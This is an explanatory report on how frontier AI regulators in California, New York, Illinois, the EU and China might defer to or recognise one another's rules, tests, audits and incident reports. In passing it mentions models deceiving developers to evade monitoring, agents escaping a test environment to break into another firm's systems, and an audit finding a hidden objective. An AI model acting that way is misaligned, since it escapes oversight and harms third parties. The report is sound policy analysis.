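# Regulatory Deference and Mutual Recognition between National AI Rules and International Agreements

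## What it means for one regulator to rely on another

A company usually trains a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models) in one country and sells access to it in many. Suppose a developer with $1 billion in yearly revenue trains such a model in California and offers it in New York, Illinois and the European Union. From January 2027 it will have to publish a safety framework under both Californian and New York law, and from January 2028 under Illinois law too. EU law requires a risk assessment that covers a longer list of risks. If the developer loses control of the model and it injures someone, the developer must report the same accident to California's Office of Emergency Services, a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services, two authorities in Illinois and the European Commission's AI Office, with deadlines between three and fifteen days.

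Regulatory deference is one way to reduce this duplication. Regulators in finance, medicines and aviation have practised it for decades, but it has hardly begun in frontier AI.

### The basic terms

*Deference* is a regulator's decision to accept another authority's rules or findings in place of some or all of its own. For example, most countries let a tourist drive on her home licence without testing her themselves. The authority that defers is the *relying regulator*, and the rules and institutions it defers to are the *recognised scheme*.

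An *equivalence decision* is a formal finding, usually by one side alone, that another scheme achieves the same result as the domestic rules. A licensing agency makes one when it lists a foreign country as a place whose drivers may swap their licence for a local one without a new test, whether or not that country does the same in return. Under *mutual recognition*, each side accepts the other's rules, or the other's test and inspection results, as when two countries agree to exchange each other's licences.

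*Substituted compliance* lets an individual firm meet a domestic duty by complying with a designated outside rule. For example, a haulage company might record its drivers' hours in the logbook its home country prescribes, and a foreign inspector would accept that logbook in place of his own country's form. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* contains a narrow version for AI. The state's new office may designate a federal rule on incident reporting, and a developer that declares it will follow that rule then counts as meeting New York's reporting duty, provided it sends the state a copy of each report.

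These devices are all meant to address *double regulation*, in which two authorities impose overlapping duties on the same conduct. A coach that runs between two countries may have to pass two brake inspections in the same month, and an AI developer may have to file two reports on one incident. Legislatures often choose double regulation deliberately. New York made the duties in its act "cumulative with any other duties or obligations imposed under other law", and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has the same sentence. In both states, therefore, complying with another authority's rules does not satisfy the act's duties unless an express exception allows it.

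### Recognition, harmonisation and preemption

Mutual recognition of rules has very different consequences from mutual recognition of test results. In the 1970s Germany allowed fruit liqueurs onto its market only if they contained at least 25 per cent alcohol, and French cassis, a blackcurrant liqueur, contained between 15 and 20. The European Court of Justice applied mutual recognition of rules in 1979, when it held that Germany could not keep out a drink lawfully made and sold in France merely because it was too weak for the German rule. Suppose Germany had instead agreed only to accept French laboratory reports. The importer would have saved the price of a second test, but the German authorities would still have kept out a cassis that a French laboratory had measured at 18 per cent.

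The same choice exists for AI. A regulator could recognise California's rules, which would mean accepting a framework written for California even where its own law requires something different. Or it could recognise only Californian test results. It would then keep its own list of risks and limits, and take an American laboratory's finding on, say, a model's ability to help with biological weapons as evidence under them. Regulators use the term conformity assessment for testing, auditing or certification that shows whether a product or firm meets a rule. Recognising tests gives away less authority than recognising rules, but it still requires trust in the people who run the tests.

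Harmonisation removes the differences between two sets of rules, so neither regulator has to tolerate them. American states have partly harmonised their AI laws. New York's original act defined a large developer by what it spent on computing. As Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains, the 2026 amendment replaced that definition with California's revenue test and cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the laws of California, New York and Illinois "substantially harmonized" and treats them as a de facto national standard.

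That description is accurate for the definitions but overstates the similarity of the filing duties. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by Pozza, Scott and White, describes New York's 72-hour reporting deadline as a marked departure from California's 15 days. Even if every deadline matched, the developer would still have to send the same report to each state. Harmonisation makes the duplicate paperwork easier to produce, but one report is enough only if a state recognises a filing made to another.

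Under preemption, a higher authority displaces the rules of a lower one. Illinois made the regulation of frontier models an exclusive state power, so Chicago cannot write its own rules. Congress may yet do the same to Illinois, but at the start of December 2026 no federal statute displaced the state frontier laws. An executive order of December 2025 had told the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but such an order does not itself repeal those laws.

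Two members of the House of Representatives, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, have proposed successive versions of a statute that would limit state AI laws. Their discussion draft of June 2026, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares with the state laws, would have barred states for three years from specifically regulating the development of AI models. Their bill of July 2026, H.R. 9925, would bar new substantive state obligations on developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that on 19 November Trahan published an outline that turns this ban into what she calls floor preemption, under which state laws more protective than the federal one would survive and weaker ones would be overridden. Someone would then have to decide which state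 laws are more protective, which is effectively an equivalence decision.

The dispute over preemption is partly about what harmonisation is worth. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports a panel at which Matt Schruers of the Computer and Communications Industry Association called for one consistent standard across fifty states, arguing that conflicting requirements burden small firms most. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections and leave courts to resolve direct conflicts. Doug Fiefia, a Utah legislator, objected to freezing state law at all, saying "Three years is a lifetime in AI." His objection also applies to recognition, because a regulator that ties its duties to an outside scheme also ties them to that scheme's pace of change.

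None of this is available between the United States and the European Union, because no authority has power over both. Sovereign states can harmonise their rules by agreement, recognise each other's rules, or accept the duplication.

### Another country, or an international scheme

Deference to another country and deference to an international scheme raise different problems, though a statute could use almost the same words for both. A foreign country has a legislature, a regulator with staff, courts and a record of fines. The relying regulator can read the country's laws, call its officials and count its inspections. It can also bargain by offering recognition in return.

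An international scheme may have few of these things. Treaties ordinarily bind states, and a company comes under them only through the national law of some party. When a statute refers to a developer's "compliance with" an international agreement, the drafter therefore has to decide what compliance means. It could mean obeying the law of a country that has implemented the agreement, or holding a certificate from a body that the agreement creates. Enforcement may depend on the member governments, including the government whose own firms are under suspicion. However, a country that joins the scheme can help write the rules it relies on, even if it is sometimes outvoted, whereas it has no say in a foreign statute.

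If one country repeals its frontier law, the regulators that relied on it lose only one of several schemes they recognise, whereas the collapse of an international scheme leaves every regulator that relied on it without its substitute at once.

The existing American provisions let a state defer to federal rules, but not to foreign law or international agreements. New York may designate only "federal laws, regulations, or guidance documents", Illinois has the same limit, and California's SB 53 likewise allows deference only to federal rules. A developer that complied fully with the EU AI Act, or with a future treaty on training, could not use these provisions in any of the three states unless a federal law, regulation or guidance document had first incorporated the substance of the Act or treaty.

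### Training compute as a legal threshold

Most frontier AI laws use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, to decide whom they cover. Engineers count these as floating-point operations, or FLOP. The similar abbreviation FLOPS usually means floating-point operations per second, which measures a chip's speed.

For a standard language model there is a good rule of thumb:

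C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training text. For each token, each parameter is used in about one multiplication and one addition when the model makes its prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more operations per parameter, which makes six in total. Some models use only part of their parameters for each token, and for these N counts only the active part. Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 33 trillion tokens requires 9.9 × 10^25 operations, just below the threshold of 10^26 set by the three American states. On 30,000 chips that each sustain 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, a run of 10^26 operations would take about 96 days.

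Legislators like the measure for practical reasons. A developer knows roughly how much computing it will use before it starts, but nobody knows what a model can do until it exists. New York could therefore define a frontier developer as one that has used, "or intends to use", the stated amount. Chip purchases and data-centre records provide evidence of computing use. Large runs are expensive, so universities and small firms stay out of scope without a special exemption, and models trained with more compute have generally been more capable. The number comes from President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of state and international rules, finds that the order remains the reference point for most state bills and was also a benchmark for EU negotiators.

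Compute is only a proxy for danger, and it may be becoming a less reliable one. When Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, the stricter predecessor of SB 53, in 2024, he warned that "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous". A few months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a strong model that it claimed to have trained cheaply. New York's legislators tried for a while to cover such models with a separate threshold for distillation, the practice of training a small model on the outputs of a larger one, but then dropped it. CSIS points out that other techniques might produce small, powerful models that a rule about distillation would miss.

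The available remedies differ in speed. The EU's AI Office can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. California's Department of Technology will review the definitions each year, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* notes that only the legislature can change them. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), from an international group of experts with co-leads in Beijing and Cambridge, goes further and defines frontier AI by capability, with no fixed compute threshold. That definition suits a report, but a company that has to determine within days whether it must file would find it hard to use.

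### The binding rules in late 2026

Five sets of binding rules matter most to the developer in the opening example and to its Chinese competitors. The EU AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models, wherever they are established, and a voluntary Code of Practice gives more detail. California's SB 53 was the first of the three American state laws. New York and Illinois built on it, and Illinois became the first of the three states to require independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services apply to services offered to the public, regardless of the size of the training run.

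| Rules | Who is covered | Threshold | Main duties | Penalties | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Providers that place models on the EU market | About 10^23 FLOP for basic duties (Commission guidance); above 10^25, or by designation, for systemic-risk duties | Basic: technical documentation, copyright policy. Systemic risk: evaluation, risk assessment and mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026; models already on the market by August 2025 have until August 2027 |
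| California SB 53 | Frontier developers; more duties for large ones | Above 10^26 FLOP; "large" means yearly revenue above $500 million | Published framework (large only), transparency reports, incident reports in 15 days, whistleblower protection | Up to $1 million per violation | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | As in California, for models developed, deployed or operating in the state | As in California | Framework and filed disclosure statement (large only), transparency reports, incident reports in 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | 1 January 2027 |
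| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | As in California | As in New York, plus yearly independent audit (large only) and whistleblower protection | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
| China, Interim Measures | Providers of generative AI services to the public in mainland China | No compute or revenue threshold; extra duties for services able to sway public opinion | Lawful training data, content controls, labelling; security assessment and algorithm filing for the opinion-swaying services | Under the cybersecurity, data and personal information laws; suspension of service | In force since 15 August 2023 |

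All three states shorten the reporting deadline to 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. CSIS's comparison lists Illinois's ordinary deadline as 15 days, but the bill's text and Morrison Foerster's summary of the signed act both give 72 hours.

The rules overlap most in their requirements for a safety framework. New York and Illinois each list ten topics that a framework must address, and the lists match almost word for word, so a developer can write one document for both. Morrison Foerster advises companies to start their Illinois compliance work from the material they prepared for the other two states. The American and European texts match less closely, but CSIS finds the same four measures throughout them: a written framework, its publication, an assessment of dangerous capabilities, and mitigation.

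Incident reporting rules overlap less than they appear to. If a thief copies a model's weights, the trained parameters that amount to the model itself, and no injury follows, the EU Code of Practice treats the theft as a serious cybersecurity breach that the developer must report within five days. New York and Illinois count stolen weights as a "critical safety incident" only if death or bodily injury results, so a European regulator that accepted New York's reports in place of its own would never hear of the theft. New York and Illinois do require a report, within 72 hours, when a developer discovers its model deceiving it outside any test to get around monitoring, in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. The European list of serious incidents consists of actual harms (to people, infrastructure, security, fundamental rights, property and the environment), and a deception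 that has so far harmed nobody fits it badly. A New York office that relied on European reports might therefore never hear of the deception.

The rules also cover different risks. The three American laws concern catastrophes, meaning single incidents that cause more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage. The European rules add large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, so a developer could satisfy all three states without writing about either. Requirements for outside scrutiny differ too. Illinois requires a yearly audit. The EU Code calls for external evaluation unless the model is similar to one already judged safe or the developer cannot find adequate experts. California and New York require only that a large developer disclose how far it used outside evaluators.

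Some models are covered by one set of rules but not another. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations is subject to all of the EU's systemic-risk duties and none of the three states' duties. CSIS, drawing on estimates by the research group Epoch AI, counted around fifteen models between 10^25 and 10^26 operations in May 2026 and only three above 10^26. These are outsiders' estimates, and the count of three may well be low because the state laws also count the computing used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A European regulator could not accept state compliance in place of compliance with its own rules for the models in between, because there would be no state compliance to inspect. Revenue creates a similar gap. If a company with $100 million in sales trains a model above 10^26 operations, the state laws require transparency and incident reports but no framework, while the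 EU's systemic-risk duties apply regardless of revenue.

Penalties also matter to a relying regulator, because it depends on the other side's enforcement as well as its rules. The developer in the opening example, with $1 billion in turnover, would face a maximum fine of 3 per cent of turnover, or $30 million, in the EU, and at most $1 million for a first violation in New York.

China's measures overlap little with the others. They exempt organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so a laboratory there could train the world's largest model for internal use without having any obligations under them. New York, by contrast, requires a large developer to send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. A Chinese security assessment of a chatbot is mainly evidence about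 the content it produces for the public, so a regulator in Albany or Brussels that wants to know about weapons or loss of control would find little in it to rely on.

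## Deciding which duties can be handed over

A developer that asks a regulator to "accept California" is asking for several things at once, because a frontier law requires developers to publish a safety framework, report accidents and protect staff who speak up, and lets an authority fine those who disobey. A regulator could accept an American laboratory's test of a model and still require developers to report accidents to it directly. The drafter therefore has to decide on each duty separately. It helps to ask where the evidence is, where the harm falls, whether anyone can reverse a mistake, and whether the relying regulator can check the other authority's work.

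### Four questions for each duty

The developer of a frontier model holds most of the evidence about it, in server logs, internal test results and the memories of staff. An authority with legal power over the premises can demand this evidence, while a foreign regulator usually has to ask for it. In July 2026, autonomous agents run by OpenAI escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that the only external investigation consisted of three researchers who spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact anything non-public from their report. California's SB 53 did not require a report of the breach because its definition of a critical safety incident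 is too narrow, so a foreign regulator that relied on California for incident reports would not have received one.

The location of the harm matters because it determines who has a reason to be careful. If a model trained in one country injures people in another, the first country's regulator answers to voters who were not hurt and may also want its own industry to succeed. Developers might move to a lax country to avoid stricter rules, as United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* (2026) warns, though it names no developer that has done so. Harm that crosses borders is also the best argument for a shared authority. Keith reports that Doug Fiefia, the Utah legislator who opposes broad federal preemption, would still leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government and keep fraud, deepfakes and children's safety for the states.

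Some mistakes are easier to reverse than others. A regulator that wrongly accepts an incomplete safety framework can ask for the missing chapter later. But if it wrongly accepts a test result and the developer then publishes the model's weights, nobody can recall the copies.

Finally, the relying regulator needs a way to notice when its partner does bad work. It might read a published document, rerun a sample of tests or send an observer to an inspection. Without any of these checks, it may learn of the problem only from an accident, as foreign aviation authorities did after accepting the American certification of the Boeing 737 MAX.

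A drafter should not simply add up the four answers. If a mistake would be irreversible and the other authority's work cannot be checked, the duty should normally stay with the national authority, even when all the evidence is abroad. The main exception is a country that cannot perform the duty itself. A small country without qualified testers, for example, may do better with a foreign test it cannot fully check than with no test. *What should be internationalised in AI governance?* (Dennis et al., 2024) lists uneven governance capacity as one of four factors that favour international governance, along with cross-border effects, regulatory arbitrage and interoperability.

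### A matrix for the drafter

The matrix applies the four questions to a country whose people use frontier models trained abroad. The entries are judgements, and a drafter in the country where the models are trained would have to change the evidence column first.

| Duty or power | Where is the evidence? | Where does the harm fall? | Can anyone reverse a mistake? | Can the relying regulator check the work? | Hand it over? |
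|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing a safety framework | In one document, often public | Indirectly, wherever people use the model | Yes, by demanding a revision | Yes, by reading the document | Yes, with an annex for risks the other law omits |
| Reporting incidents | With the developer and the victims | Wherever people use the model | Partly: a late report still helps, but the lost hours are gone | Poorly: a missing report looks like a quiet month | Share the form and the portal; keep the definition and a direct copy |
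| Testing models | With the developer, though some tests need only ordinary access | Wherever people use the model | Rarely, once the weights are public | Yes, by rerunning a sample with enough access | Accept results; keep the decision on acceptable risk |
| Auditing | In the developer's internal records | Wherever a hidden failure causes damage | Usually, at the next audit | Partly, with the full report and the auditor's papers | Yes, if the scope matches and the full report is available |
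| Approving training runs | In data centres and the developer's plans | Potentially everywhere | Until the run ends; hardly at all after theft or release | Only through inspection or other verification | Only to a scheme with working verification; keep control of sales at home |
| Protecting whistleblowers | With the employee and the employer | On the employee, where she works | Pay and job, yes; an exposed identity, no | Poorly: employers hide retaliation | No; add the foreign authority to the list of protected recipients |
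| Emergency orders | Scattered and incomplete | At home, perhaps within hours | An unnecessary order, yes; a missed chance to act, no | Not in time | No |
| Penalties | In the case file | On the people the law protects | Yes, by appeal or refund | Yes, where decisions are public | No; take foreign fines into account |

Safety frameworks are the easiest duty to hand over, but it is easier for European regulators to rely on American frameworks than the reverse. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, compares the three American state laws with the EU Code of Practice duty by duty. The states require large developers to publish their frameworks. The Code requires developers to share their frameworks with the AI Office, and to publish a summary only where that is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk. A European official can therefore download a Californian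 framework and look for gaps, but an American official who wanted to rely on a European one would first have to obtain it.

A shared form for incident reports saves the developer most of the work. New York's exception for federal reporting rules fits the matrix, because the developer must still send the state a copy. Even a good match may not last, however, because New York's regulator can make rules under its act (Future of Privacy Forum, *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart*, 2026). New York could therefore change which incidents developers must report before California's legislature amended its own definition. Regulators can also pass reports to each other. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange confidential safety reports over a platform that financial regulators already use.

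An audit may check a developer's procedures without testing its models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines an audit as rigorous third-party evaluation of a developer's systems and practices, and verification of its claims, with deep and secure access to non-public information. The yearly audit in Illinois is much narrower. METR describes it as a procedural check of whether the developer wrote, published and followed its framework, which leaves aside whether the models are safe. A European regulator that accepted an Illinois audit as proof of safety would be relying on a judgement that the auditor never made. It would also receive only the redacted report that the developer publishes, since the act lets only two Illinois authorities request the full one.

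The relying regulator can also ask who checks the auditors. In September 2026 California created a register of AI auditors. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, a registered auditor may not evaluate its own earlier work and must keep its reports and supporting documents for at least ten years. It also may not assign anyone who, within the previous twelve months, was materially responsible at the audited company for the subject of the audit. Registration becomes compulsory in January 2029, although the governor has since brought some of the deadlines forward by about a year. A foreign regulator could accept Californian audits only from registered auditors, but registration shows only that an auditor is formally independent, not that it does good work.

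None of the four laws in METR's comparison requires a developer to get approval for a training run, so for now a regulator has no foreign approval to accept. Even if such approval were required, a country that hosts no frontier training would have no runs to approve. In practice, it would decide whether to let a company sell a model whose training another authority had approved.

Whistleblower protection depends on where a person works. SB 53 protects California-based employees who take evidence of catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues. The list does not include the European AI Office, which runs an online tool for whistleblowers, so an engineer in San Francisco who used the tool could not be sure of protection under California law. Adding a foreign regulator to the list would help that regulator more than any recognition of California's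 rules would.

A government should keep its own emergency powers, partly because the authority it defers to may have none. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. CSIS finds no such provision in the newer bills in California, New York, Illinois and Michigan. Several bills in Congress would create ways to suspend or shut down dangerous systems, but none had become law as of November 2026, according to Tam's *United States*. Governments that do act in an emergency tend to put their own interests first. On 12 June 2026, the US government issued an export directive that blocked people who were not US citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Foreign officials who needed those models for their own tests would have lost access.

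### How the Oxford brief sorts shared tasks

Deference is only one way for two authorities to divide work. In *Looking Ahead*, a policy brief from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues (2025) asked how the EU AI Office and the UK AI Security Institute should divide their work. The AI Office is a regulator that can investigate breaches of the AI Act. The institute tests models and advises the British government but does not enforce rules.

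The brief distinguishes four levels of engagement. In *collaboration*, staff of both institutions work on a problem together. In *coordination*, each institution adapts its own work so the results fit together and neither unnecessarily repeats the other's effort. *Communication* means sharing information without expecting the other to change its work. *Separation* means acting independently.

| Level | Tasks the brief places there | Reasons |
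|---|---|---|
| Collaboration | Technical standards, international engagement, some joint testing, exchanges of researchers | Little sensitive information; more influence together; neither can solve the problem alone |
| Coordination | Developing, running and interpreting model evaluations | Results should be comparable; each side can specialise |
| Communication | Risk monitoring and incident reporting | Mandates and definitions of an incident differ |
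| Separation | Evaluations that touch national security, exploratory research on future trends, some risk thresholds and foreign relationships | Secrecy, limited staff, different political priorities |

Testing falls under coordination largely because the two institutions had different strengths. By March 2025 the British institute had evaluated 16 models and made good progress on tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, while the AI Office had not yet carried out a technical evaluation. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that the institute could lead on new testing methods and the AI Office on standardising them for regulatory use. They add the condition that specialisation should benefit both sides, and say it fails when one side's results matter only in its own country.

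They are more cautious about incidents, and recommend that each institution pass on the reports it receives with a guide to interpreting them, because the same word may mean different things in London and Brussels. In the matrix, too, the relying regulator shares the paperwork but keeps its own definition.

The categories are looser than they appear in the table, because the brief also lists fifteen common activities and offers ideas at nearly every level for each. To interpret evaluations, for example, it proposes both collaboration, through mutual recognition of results, and separation, through deliberate duplication when the methods are uncertain. The brief argues from the institutions' mandates and records, so it offers no evidence that any of these arrangements works. It gives most weight to secrecy and efficiency and says little about whether a mistake can be reversed. Two institutions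 could divide the work efficiently and still miss each other's errors.

### When a second review is worth its cost

Suppose a foreign authority has reviewed a model and passed it, and the home regulator is deciding whether to review it again. A second review prevents a loss only if the model has a dangerous fault, the first reviewer missed the fault and the second reviewer catches it. It is worth paying for when

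C < p × m × d × L

Here C is the cost of the second review, p is the chance of a dangerous fault, m is the chance that the first reviewer misses it, d is the chance that the second reviewer catches a fault the first missed, and L is the loss the fault would cause.

Suppose p = 2%, m = 20%, d = 30% and L = $1 billion. Among 10,000 such models, 200 would have a dangerous fault. The first reviewer would miss 40 of these, and the second would catch 12 of the 40. Preventing 12 losses of $1 billion would save $12 billion, so a second review is worth up to $1.2 million per model.

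These inputs are illustrative. Nobody has reliable measurements of p, m or d for frontier models, but L matches the damage threshold in the three American states' legal definition of a catastrophe. That threshold is a minimum, so the average loss that meets it would be larger.

The value depends heavily on how different the two reviews are. If the second reviewer were as good as the first and their errors were independent, it would catch 80% of what the first missed, and the review would be worth $3.2 million. A d of 30% therefore already assumes that the reviewers share many blind spots. A second reviewer that only reruns the same tests may notice a misread result, but it cannot find a fault that the tests cannot detect. If one miss in ten comes from a misread result, and the rerun catches 30% of those, d falls to 3%.

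| Loss (L) | Same tests (d = 3%) | Partly different tests (d = 30%) | Independent and equally good (d = 80%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $12,000 | $120,000 | $320,000 |
| $1 billion | $120,000 | $1.2 million | $3.2 million |
| $10 billion | $1.2 million | $12 million | $32 million |

A regulator that wants a second review should therefore ask for different tests or deeper access. Goyal and colleagues describe an earlier auditing exercise in which a team with a model's weights and training data uncovered a hidden objective, while a team limited to ordinary queries did not. Their own experiments varied an auditor's access, data and computing power. Access to a model's internal workings was decisive for detecting a developer that replaced the model's real responses with false ones. Additional queries and computing power mattered more than access for estimating whether a model treated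 two groups equally. Both experiments used small models built for the purpose, so they are weak evidence of how large the effect would be in a frontier model. They suggest that a regulator without access to a model's internals should choose its second review carefully, because a review without that access would add almost nothing for some faults.

The formula leaves out false alarms. If the second reviewer wrongly objects to 1% of safe models, and each objection costs $50 million in delay, the expected cost is 0.98 × 0.01 × $50 million, or $490,000 per model. That would use up about two-fifths of the $1.2 million. The formula also assumes that the regulator can act on what it finds, but the review may prevent nothing if the regulator has no power to stop or restrict the model.

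The choice of L is partly political. A country that expects to bear a tenth of a $1 billion loss, and ignores the rest, would value the review at only $120,000. If every country reasons this way, each may decline a review worth $1.2 million to all of them together. They could instead share the cost of one good second review. The value of further reviews falls quickly. A third review would be worth $840,000 if it also caught 30% of the remaining faults, but in practice it would probably catch fewer, because the faults that survive two reviews are harder to find.

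### What duplicated compliance costs

Most of the published figures below for the cost of AI compliance are estimates for a single set of rules. None isolates what a frontier developer pays because a second authority imposes the same duty.

*EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), from The Future Society, a think tank that favoured stricter rules for large models, provides the most useful estimate for testing the formula. It estimates the cost of complying with a European Parliament proposal then under negotiation. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, external evaluation would cost €410,201. The whole package (internal evaluation, external evaluation, documentation and quality management) would cost roughly €1.4 million, or 0.07% of an investment of about €2 billion. For a model a hundred times smaller, the share would be 1.34%. These are rough estimates, made when the market for external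 evaluation hardly existed.

Taken at face value, these figures support deciding duty by duty. A second external evaluation would cost roughly $500,000, which is below the $1.2 million limit given by the illustrative formula. With the other inputs unchanged, it would be worth its cost as long as d exceeded about one in eight. Repeating the whole package would cost around $1.6 million, which is above the limit. A real developer would reuse much of its documentation, so duplication would probably cost less than this.

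The US Commerce Department estimated the burden of a narrower duty, its proposed quarterly reports on advanced models and computing clusters, at 5,000 hours a year in total for at most fifteen companies. Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, published by the American Enterprise Institute, calculates that this is 333 hours per company. Three business groups told the department that its total was much too low. Rinehart then asked three chatbots to play a compliance officer, and their estimates for the first year ranged from 280 to 1,140 hours. The chatbots' estimates are weak evidence, but official estimates can be badly wrong too. Rinehart cites a 2018 review by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, which found one paperwork estimate too low by as much as $270 million and another too high by more than 12 million hours.

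Much larger estimates appear in the debate over preemption. Crenshaw and Richards (2025), of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, project that applying Colorado's AI law nationwide could eliminate up to 713,000 jobs and reduce output by up to $53.7 billion by 2030. The Colorado law targets algorithmic discrimination, so the projection has little bearing on frontier developers. It also assumes one uniform law rather than a patchwork of different state laws. *The Need for and Pathways to AI Regulatory and Technical Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank et al., 2025) repeats an Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation estimate that compatible frameworks could increase cross-border AI services by 11 to 44% a year. That forecast covers trade in general and does not show how much of the gain would come from removing duplicate safety duties.

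Chemical regulators can quantify what they save by sharing tests, and AI regulators could collect similar evidence by asking developers to record how many hours they spend on each filing and how much of it they reuse. Meanwhile, they can reduce C while keeping the second review. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) accompanied a proposal to create a single mechanism for the cybersecurity incident reports that several EU laws require from companies. A similar portal for frontier AI would let a developer describe an accident once, while each authority still received the report and made its own decision.

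## Writing the recognition clause

A shared portal spares developers from entering the same information repeatedly, but they must still report to every authority that uses it. If a legislature wants one report to satisfy two laws, it needs a clause that gives the outside rule legal effect in its own jurisdiction. The drafter has to decide who chooses the outside rule, how a developer opts to use it, who punishes a breach, and what happens when the rule is amended.

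### California's clause, step by step

California's SB 53 deals with most of these points in three short subdivisions of section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code. The section, which the legal database CounselStack reproduces, requires a frontier developer that discovers a critical safety incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Subdivisions (h) to (j) offer a substitute for that duty, which could apply if, for example, the US Commerce Department adopted a rule requiring developers to report the same incidents to it within ten days.

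1. *Designation.* The office may adopt a regulation that names the federal rule. The federal reporting standards must be "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's, and the rule's purpose must be to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. A strict federal rule on leaks of customer data would therefore not qualify. The office has a choice, so a developer cannot demand a designation.
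2. *Declaration.* A developer that wants to use the federal rule declares this to the office. Any other developer stays under the 15-day rule.
3. *Deemed compliance.* The law now treats the developer as complying with the state's section to the extent that it meets the federal rule. It reports to the Commerce Department and owes the office no report of its own.
4. *Breach.* If the developer misses the federal deadline, it violates California law too, and the state can seek its own penalty of up to $1 million.
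5. *Revocation.* The office must revoke its regulation if the federal rule stops meeting the conditions for designation. Developers then return to the 15-day rule. A developer can also withdraw its declaration, and the section sets no notice period.

The fourth step means the state does not have to prove that the developer also broke the original 15-day rule. It can also make voluntary rules binding. There is ordinarily no penalty for departing from federal guidance, but California could penalise a developer that declared it would follow a designated guidance document and then did not.

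The same step gives developers a reason to avoid the clause. A report on day 12 satisfies California's ordinary rule but breaches the imagined federal one. If the developer has declared that it will follow the federal rule, that report breaches both laws, so a cautious company might file twice instead. A less cautious one could withdraw its declaration on day 9, on seeing that it would be late, and return to California's 15-day deadline. The drafter could prevent this by making a withdrawal apply only to incidents the developer discovers afterwards.

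Subdivision (h) also lets the office designate a federal text that does not require reports to be sent to California. The office reviews developers' reports, may pass them to the governor, the legislature and other agencies, and from January 2027 must publish an anonymised summary each year. If every developer reported only to Washington, the office would have little to review except reports from the public. It would also struggle to use its penalty, because it would learn of a late report only if a federal official told it. New York avoids both problems by requiring a copy. The clause also needs to address confidentiality, because California exempts reports to its own office from the state's public records law but cannot exempt reports filed in Washington from the federal one.

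Revocation is mandatory once the conditions fail, but the section assigns nobody to check them and sets no deadline. California agencies normally have to publish a proposed change and allow at least 45 days for comment, so a developer could keep using a weakened federal rule for months. The section also does not cover an incident that the developer discovered before the revocation and has not yet reported.

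### Narrow coverage

Deemed compliance applies only to section 22757.13, which covers incidents. SB 53's requirements for the safety framework, the transparency reports and large developers' summaries of risk from internal use are in another section, and developers cannot meet them by complying with a federal text instead.

It is unclear whether the office has designated any text. Congress had not passed a frontier incident-reporting law by the start of December 2026, but the clause also allows guidance, which doesn't need a vote in Congress. New York and Illinois have similar clauses, also limited to federal texts.

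The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, shows how difficult the first designation could be. Its 15-day deadline matched California's, but the Future of Privacy Forum points out that its definition of a critical safety incident was both broader than the state laws', because it did not require actual harm, and narrower, because it left out models that deceive their developers to escape monitoring. SB 53 does not define "substantially equivalent", so the office would have had to decide whether extra reports of stolen weights could make up for missing reports of deception. A drafter can avoid this problem by requiring the outside text to match each category of incident separately.

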